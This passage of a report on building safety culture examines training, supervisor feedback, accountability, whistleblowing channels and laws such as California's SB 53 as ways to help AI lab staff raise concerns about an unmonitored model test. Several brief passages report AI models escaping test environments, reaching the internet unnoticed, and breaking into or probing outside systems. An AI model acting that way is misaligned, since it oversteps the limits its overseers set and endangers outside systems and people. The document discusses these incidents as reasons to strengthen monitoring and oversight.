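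Accidents are too rare for any one airline to judge the training by its own record. Flying became much safer in the decades after airlines introduced the training. Over the same period, though, they got more reliable engines and systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement came from crews speaking up.

Pilots also work within rules that support what the course teaches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, made the training compulsory for airline crews in the 1990s. Since 1981, it has banned non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, so a first officer who objects to chatter during a landing can cite a rule. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting incidents, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional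 violations. This gives pilots some protection when they admit a mistake, and lets other crews learn from it. An engineer who took a course modelled on crew resource management would learn the techniques but lack most of these supports.

### Changing what supervisors talk about

The psychologist Dov Zohar changed what supervisors in Israeli factories talked about with their workers, rather than training the workers. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), researchers repeatedly asked workers about their most recent conversation with their supervisor. Each week, the researchers told each supervisor what share of these conversations had dealt with safety. The supervisor's boss got the same figures and made clear that safety was a high priority.

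The share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to 58%. Earplug use rose from 25% to 73% and was still at that level five months later. Minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback. Accounts differ on the 18 comparison groups, where injuries rose according to *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the FAA, but did not change according to a later paper by Zohar himself.

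That later paper, *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003), repeated the experiment in three more plants. Every two weeks, section managers told each supervisor how they compared with the others and set a target. Senior managers also saw the results alongside production figures, so they could check whether safety was reducing output.

| Plant | Conversations about safety, before and after | Unsafe behaviour, before and after |
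|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% to 70% | About 20% to nearly zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% to 65% | About 30% to nearly zero |
| Pasta and baked goods | 54% to 68% | 16% to nearly zero |
| Dairy | 15% to nearly 50% | Down to about 30% |

In the refinery and the dairy, supervisors kept talking about safety more often even after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria think this happened because senior managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. But none of the three plants had a comparison group, and the pasta company had a new owner known for its emphasis on safety.

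The dairy had a problem like the engineer's. Staff were supposed to close the doors between parts of the plant, but this meant that people pushing carts or driving forklifts had to stop twice at every door, so many jammed the doors open. This habit improved least. Attention from a supervisor was enough to get people to wear earplugs, but it worked less well when safe behaviour slowed the job down. A lab should likewise expect a supervisor's attention to work better for getting staff to switch on a standard monitor than for getting them to postpone a test.

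The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) studied 26 teams at a company that makes large metal structures. The researchers phoned workers at random times and asked how important their supervisor had seemed to consider safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. Half the supervisors then had two private sessions, six weeks apart, to look at their own results and choose targets. Graduate students with about an hour's training ran the sessions, which took 30 to 45 minutes each.

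Two outside inspectors, who didn't know which teams were in which group, rated how well each team was protected against hazards. The average rating rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 for teams whose supervisors had received feedback, and went from 6.2 to 6.1 for the other teams. Workers in the feedback group also reported a better safety climate and a lighter workload. The supervisors had started putting less emphasis on speed, which may explain the lighter workload.

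The study has some flaws. It had only 13 teams in each group, and when one supervisor refused to take part, the researchers moved his team to the comparison group and replaced it with another. Some of the published averages for messages about teamwork are below 1, although the scale ran from 1 to 3, so at least those figures must be wrong or on a different scale. The inspectors' ratings don't depend on these averages.

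This could be classed as either organisational change or training for managers. Zohar and Luria call the feedback an additional training method. It differs from a course mainly because supervisors kept receiving feedback on their own conduct while they worked, and in the earlier experiments their bosses were asking about the same figures. A lab could copy it by phoning engineers at random and asking whether their manager's last conversation with them was about safety, the launch date or both.

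### Making somebody responsible for the result

Research on diversity programmes compares training and accountability more broadly. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They asked when each workplace had adopted various measures, then used federal employment records to track the shares of white women, black women and black men among its managers.

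Diversity training was among the least effective measures. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made somebody responsible for progress, for example by appointing a committee or full-time staff. Training also worked better in those workplaces, so the study supports combining training with assigned responsibility more than it supports abandoning training.

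Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between employers. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive appointed a diversity committee and would have promoted more women without it. Promotions are also easier to measure than safety, and a committee can see within a year whether the figures have changed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out a whole policy. A lab could also make one manager responsible for a single number, such as the share of tests that had a working monitor and someone ready to respond to it. The manager would then have a reason to listen to the engineer, who is helping to improve that number. But the manager would also have a reason to redefine what counts as a test, so someone else should count the tests.

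### Whether organisational change beats training

The studies generally suggest that changing a routine, or what managers are accountable for, works better than training alone. Beckel and colleagues describe an especially clear case of training falling short. Construction supervisors took a 2.5-hour course in safety leadership. Up to four weeks later, they reported understanding it better and intending to use it more, but the researchers found no measurable change among their workers.

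More intensive programmes have done better. At Union Pacific, an American railway, employees gave one another feedback on unsafe behaviour, the company analysed and fixed safety problems, and managers had leadership training. Beckel and colleagues report that risky behaviour fell by 80% and derailments and other incidents by 81%. But like the VHA, Union Pacific used these measures together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

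In some cases, training managers also seems to have been enough to start a change. At a Swedish forestry company, managers attended 14 days of lectures and then had to improve something in their own units. One manager worked on how staff shared information and reported safety problems. Employees' ratings of the safety climate rose. However, 79% of the managers but only 32% of employees credited the programme with safety improvements. There was also apparently no comparison group.

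Beckel and colleagues suggest that broad programmes are likely to work better than narrow ones. They base this partly on what US government leaders recommended in focus groups, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the two. They found studies through expert suggestions and a targeted search, so they may have missed failed programmes that were never reported in a journal.

The review was organised around ten traits of a good safety culture and found no studies of ways to improve two of them, a questioning attitude and decision-making. These are among the traits on which an AI lab would most want evidence, because an engineer needs a questioning attitude to notice that a test may have produced no alerts because the monitor wasn't running, and the lab needs good decision-making to choose whether to delay a launch for the test.

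None of these studies randomly assigned some workplaces to training, some to organisational change, some to both and some to neither. Without all four groups, readers can easily credit the wrong part. Suppose a lab gives some of its teams a course and a rule requiring monitoring, and monitoring rises from 30% to 80% of their tests. Either column below could fit this result.

| What the team gets | Tests monitored if the course does most of the work | Tests monitored if the course and rule need each other |
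|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| Course only | 70% | 35% |
| Rule only | 40% | 45% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

A study like the VHA's measures only the top and bottom rows, which are identical in the two columns, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the lab could drop the rule and keep most of the benefit. In the second, it would lose nearly all of the benefit by dropping the rule and most of it by dropping the course. A large lab may have enough teams to run the four-way comparison itself, and could get an answer within months by counting monitored tests.

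### How far this carries over to AI labs

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that a safety culture will be harder to build in AI than in the industries people usually compare it with. People in AI disagree about what the risks are. Many risks are rare or in the future, and they threaten other people more than the staff who create them. Staff therefore don't get the regular reminders that keep people careful in more obviously dangerous jobs.

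He also points out that most safety cultures depend on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present dangers. Many AI risks don't fit such routines. AI companies inherited some of their habits from academia, where few researchers think of their work as dangerous, and from start-ups that value speed. By contrast, an airline knows that a serious safety problem can halt its operations.

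Surgery, like AI work, can endanger people other than those doing it, so the hospital results don't depend on staff protecting themselves. Zohar's workers are less comparable to AI engineers because they were often protecting their own hearing, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. But a surgeon usually knows the patient's name and often learns within days if something went wrong, while an AI engineer may never find out.

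Slow feedback is the more serious problem. A typical VHA hospital in the study had about 850 sampled operations a year, so at 17 deaths per 1,000 it could expect about 14 deaths. That number would commonly vary by about 4 (√14 ≈ 3.7), or roughly a quarter, by chance alone. A single hospital therefore couldn't reliably detect an 18% improvement in one year, and the researchers needed data from more than a hundred hospitals to do so. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and serious accidents are much rarer there than deaths after surgery, so counting them would give a lab almost no evidence of whether its training worked.

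The usual reply is that labs no longer have to wait for disasters, because near misses have become frequent. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found earlier cases of its models reaching the internet unnoticed. Incidents like these give staff something recent and concrete to discuss. They also make some disagreements about risk less important, since an engineer and a manager who disagree about whether AI could threaten humanity may still agree that a model in a closed test should stay inside it.

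This answers Manheim's point about feedback for some risks but not for others. Escapes from a test environment happen often enough for a lab to count them if somebody is monitoring. Near misses may be much harder to recognise when the danger is that a released model helps someone make a biological weapon, because most of the preparation would happen out of the lab's sight. Near misses can also make people less careful, as happened at NASA when managers got used to foam strikes after many shuttles had returned safely. A lab therefore needs to investigate an escape that did no damage as one that could have caused harm.

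The evidence from other industries should apply especially well to the engineer's unmonitored test, because the danger is present every time the team runs a capable model and a short routine can address it. Before each test, the team could confirm aloud what the model can access, who will receive the alerts and what would make them stop. Afterwards, they could spend a few minutes discussing anything that surprised them. The VHA's experience suggests that the lab should keep checking for at least a year whether these conversations take place, and Ontario's suggests that it shouldn't rely on the teams' own reports.

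Routines of this kind would help less with a decision that a lab makes only once, such as whether to train a model far more capable than any before it, because no team can practise it hundreds of times and compare the results. Manheim sees some promise in analysing risks before they appear, in *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and in audits. He warns, however, that audits help most in companies that already care about safety, and that elsewhere people tend to treat them as a formality.

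## Rules and outside pressure that give staff concerns force in AI labs

If the engineer's manager refuses to postpone the unmonitored test, training has little more to offer. The outcome then depends on whether someone other than the manager has to respond, whether the company can dismiss the engineer for asking, and whether anyone outside the company can find out. Labs, lawmakers and campaigners have created several ways to raise concerns like this one, most of them since 2024.

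### Reporting channels inside the labs

Anthropic staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer if they think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2 of the policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic also promised to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches, and to create a way to report the officer's conduct to the board. It promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

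The officer can act on a report because they and the chief executive decide whether development and release go ahead. But an engineer who objects to one of those decisions is complaining to one of the people who made it. A report about a poor decision may not count as a report about the officer's conduct, and if it doesn't, it would not go to the board.

OpenAI has a Raising Concerns Policy, which it updated in January 2026, and a hotline called the Integrity Line. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade AI companies twice a year, gives the policy full marks for two deadlines, under which OpenAI should acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it within three months what it is doing about it. Anthropic got no marks for either deadline.

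These deadlines suit complaints about misconduct better than complaints about tests. If the engineer reports the missing monitor three weeks before a launch, OpenAI could reply about ten weeks after the launch and still meet the deadline. Neither assessment mentions a rule that would delay a test while someone investigates a report about it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a separate route for concerns, but an engineer's worry presumably reaches the group only if a safety team includes it in a report. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee but 50% for the committee's power to challenge management, because leaders can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leaders' ability to override the group. The board can overrule those leaders, but only if it learns of the problem.

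### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues also scored each company's framework for how well it supports staff who speak up. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The other seven got 10% or less, including Google DeepMind and Meta, which got zero. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework.

OpenAI scored 25% largely because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. The policy itself contains that promise, but the researchers assessed only frameworks.

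The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, taken partly from the EU's whistleblowing directive. It based the scores on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. The table gives the four highest-scoring companies' marks out of ten.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
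| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |

All four companies got full marks for covering reports of inadequate risk management, which includes poor monitoring and pressure to deploy a model despite the danger. The engineer's complaint should therefore qualify at any of them. The marks are lowest for what happens after someone files a complaint. None of the nine companies got credit for measuring how reports turn out, or for checking for retaliation after an investigation ends.

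To score well on the index's training criterion, a company has to train all employees regularly in its reporting system and give managers and investigators special courses. Meta got ten out of ten and every other company got zero. Yet the reviewers criticised Meta most sharply for its treatment of critics, because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A company can evidently teach its staff how to report a concern and still try to silence a former employee. But one company can't show that training makes no difference, and some of the zeros may mean only that a company didn't mention its courses.

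Reviewers also thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers worse than their policies would suggest. But both assessments mainly grade documents, so a lab that ignored its own excellent policy could outscore one that treated critics well but wrote little down. The index's evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. An anonymous staff survey would be a more direct measure. The Future of Life Institute lists as good practice a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

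### Rules that the company can rewrite

A channel for reporting breaches covers only the rules in force when someone uses it. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. An employee who thought Anthropic was going ahead without adequate safeguards might have had a breach to report under the earlier version, but the same decision might comply with version 3.

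Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length. They contrast this with xAI, which gave no clear reasons when it weakened several promises between February and August 2025. For example, xAI had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but later wrote only that it "may" do so. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was much harsher, saying that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges to pause.

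Companies need to revise their frameworks as models change, and a published explanation at least lets staff challenge the company's reasoning. Staff could do this more effectively if the lab told them about a proposed change before making it. Neither assessment scores companies on whether they give staff this notice.

### Checklists and specialist staff

Earlier research on fairness in AI suggests that how well practical tools work also depends on the organisation. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for spotting unfair treatment by AI systems. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a formal process and strengthen the position of individuals already pushing for fairness. But they warned that teams may misuse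 a checklist that doesn't fit their needs, and that its effect may depend on the company's culture.

Employing specialists has similar limits. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed people who worked on responsible AI in industry for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Interviewees often complained that nobody was accountable for results, incentives rewarded other work, and companies mostly reacted to outside pressure.

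Both studies rely on practitioners' accounts of fairness work from several years before today's labs and models, so they can't show how often a checklist or a specialist fails. But they fit the engineer's case. A monitoring checklist gives the engineer an official reason to ask about an empty box, but somebody still has to be willing to delay the launch until the team can tick it. If Rakova and colleagues' interviewees were typical, that willingness may have to come from outside the company.

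### What the law protects

US law protects many employees who report that their employer has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this does little for someone who reports an AI danger that is not yet illegal. The paper comes from advocates, as Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), but the gap is real, since in most places no law requires a lab to monitor a test.

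California's SB 53 was the first US state law with whistleblower protection specific to AI. The EU has wider rules, and Congress has been considering a federal bill.

| | Who it protects | Which concerns qualify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | In force since January 2026 |
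| EU whistleblowing directive and AI Act | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in the areas it covers | Directive in force; protection for reports about the AI Act due from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law on AI, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Still a bill |

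SB 53 protects employees who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Their officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for reports that accuse them personally. A concern can therefore reach the board against the wishes of the employee's manager.

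SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only some lab staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose. Under SB 53, an engineer whose job is to test models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but one who trains them may not. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few unmonitored tests would clearly pose a danger on that scale.

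The other ground for a report, a violation of SB 53, may be more useful to the engineer. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. If the framework promises to monitor tests like this one, leaving the monitor off could break the law. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives a lab a reason to write only that it "may" monitor its tests, because that wording is hard to violate. A lab is also free to change its framework, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

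Employees also have to prove that the company retaliated. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove. SB 53 makes it easier to prove for the reports the law covers. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

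Even a fairly strong law may not change an employee's calculation much. In an earlier invented example, an engineer faced a 10% chance of losing $2 million if she raised a concern, and the concern had a 5% chance of changing what the lab did. Suppose a law would let her recover the full amount in one case out of four. Her expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $150,000, so the change would have to be worth $3 million to her, instead of $4 million, to justify raising the concern. If the lab were twice as likely to act on her concern, the figure would fall to $2 million without any new law. But a law may also deter companies from retaliating, which would reduce the 10% chance of loss.

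European law gives staff more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect even someone who goes to the press, if official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger. It might cover an engineer in a Dublin office, but probably not a colleague in San Francisco. In late 2025, the EU also launched a tool for securely reporting concerns about AI companies.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a measure on "healthy risk culture". In one of its examples, a company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. In another, staff say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns. The yearly reminder is a small piece of in-house training. It should help employees who don't know that their company has a reporting channel,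 but it will do less for those who know about the channel and don't trust it.

The federal bill would suit the engineer best because it would protect people in any role who reasonably believe their company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

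Someone would have to reintroduce the bill after the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but that it is unclear how lawmakers will use it. Congress could also weaken existing rules. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe a draft bill that would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year but override state laws on AI model development for three years. Those laws could include SB 53, depending on the bill's final wording.

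### Companies' case for confidentiality

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Executives also worry that their companies would become unmanageable if any unhappy employee could release documents and call it whistleblowing, according to Transformer. Secrecy can serve safety too, because a public account of which tests a lab fails to monitor, or how to get past a safeguard, could help an attacker before the lab fixes the problem.

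These arguments are good reasons not to let staff publish whatever they like, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, who can investigate without telling competitors anything. The engineer can also describe a missing monitor without explaining how the model works. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which suggests it thinks some legal protection is compatible with keeping its secrets.

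Koch argues that good reporting channels benefit companies because leaders hear about problems while they are still small. He is an advocate, so he could be expected to say this, but the journalist who wrote Transformer's article has a similar impression from working with whistleblowers. Most had raised the matter informally, usually more than once, and nearly all had then tried an official channel before going to the media. A company that wants to keep its secrets therefore has a selfish reason to respond to the first complaint.

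### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer could discover the unmonitored test even if the engineer reported nothing. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows its framework. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

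Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for independent external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. California passed laws that month on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

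Staff who keep concerns from managers will also keep them from a reviewer who relies on interviews. Suppose a reviewer interviews ten engineers, three of whom know that some tests run without monitoring. If each of the three independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it, the reviewer has a 49% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8³). If they follow one another's lead, so that either all three mention it or none do, the chance is only 20%. When nobody mentions it, the reviewer may report that staff raised no concerns, which will make the lab look safer than it did before the review.

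For something like monitoring, the reviewer can avoid much of this problem by comparing the lab's list of tests with its monitoring logs. Interviews are still necessary for things that leave no record, such as a manager discouraging questions. Reviewers could interview former employees as well as current ones, and not tell the company who said what. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, has asked for written rules on dealing with outside auditors, and staff may want them too.

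### Open letters and resignations

Employees who can't get their concerns addressed inside a company can go public together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Current staff seem to find even a joint letter risky, since only one of the seven signatories AIWI names, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, is a current lab employee.

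A larger group of more than 1,000 AI researchers has since signed a statement supporting international coordination so that governments could slow AI development if necessary, according to Newsit's Greek report *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic*. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety.

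In early September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he left two months before his shares were due to vest and a week after he moved from training models to safety research. He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but no longer believed that any company could responsibly develop AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion that preventing a race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

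Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI then paused training its most capable models and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

The attention Coxon attracted may well have helped, but Amodei and Altman might have acted when they did even if he had stayed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said in June that they were open to a slowdown if others joined in. In September, they and Google also disclosed further cases of their models breaking into or probing outside systems.

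Coxon was also asking for something no manager at Anthropic could have given him, so it made sense to appeal to the public. A post about an unmonitored test is unlikely to spread widely, and if the engineer resigned over it, the lab would lose the person most likely to check the next test.

AIWI's review of 22 cases is a broader source on what happens when insiders speak out. It covers six people who gave their names and 16 anonymous disclosures. In all six named cases the company changed something, but the changes varied a great deal:

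- Google dropped a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned and campaigned against it.
- Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator after Shane Jones complained about violent and sexual pictures, but never took the product off the market.
- Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He received about £10,000 in compensation.
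- Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped expose its terms, which OpenAI then changed.

Kokotajlo is the only one of the six who worked at a company founded to develop advanced AI. The change he helped bring about concerned departing staff, not how OpenAI tests its models.

The fact that all six named cases led to change could easily result from how AIWI picked its 22 cases from more than 70. If none of the unpublished or anonymous cases led to any change, the rate across 70 cases would be about 9%. If all of them did, it would be 100%, and the review doesn't include enough information to narrow that range. Even the 70 leave out people who gave up quietly. AIWI also relied on public information and did not contact the companies, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the whistleblower.

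Journalists reported all 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. In one OpenAI case, insiders said the company had cut the time for safety tests on its flagship models from months to days, and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure is now far outpacing disclosure by named insiders. Part of the increase in anonymous cases may come from journalists looking harder for such stories.

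AIWI has also set up an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate the concerns they raise. Staff who volunteer to respond may not be typical of lab employees, but some may have told a manager about a problem, seen no result and never mentioned it again.
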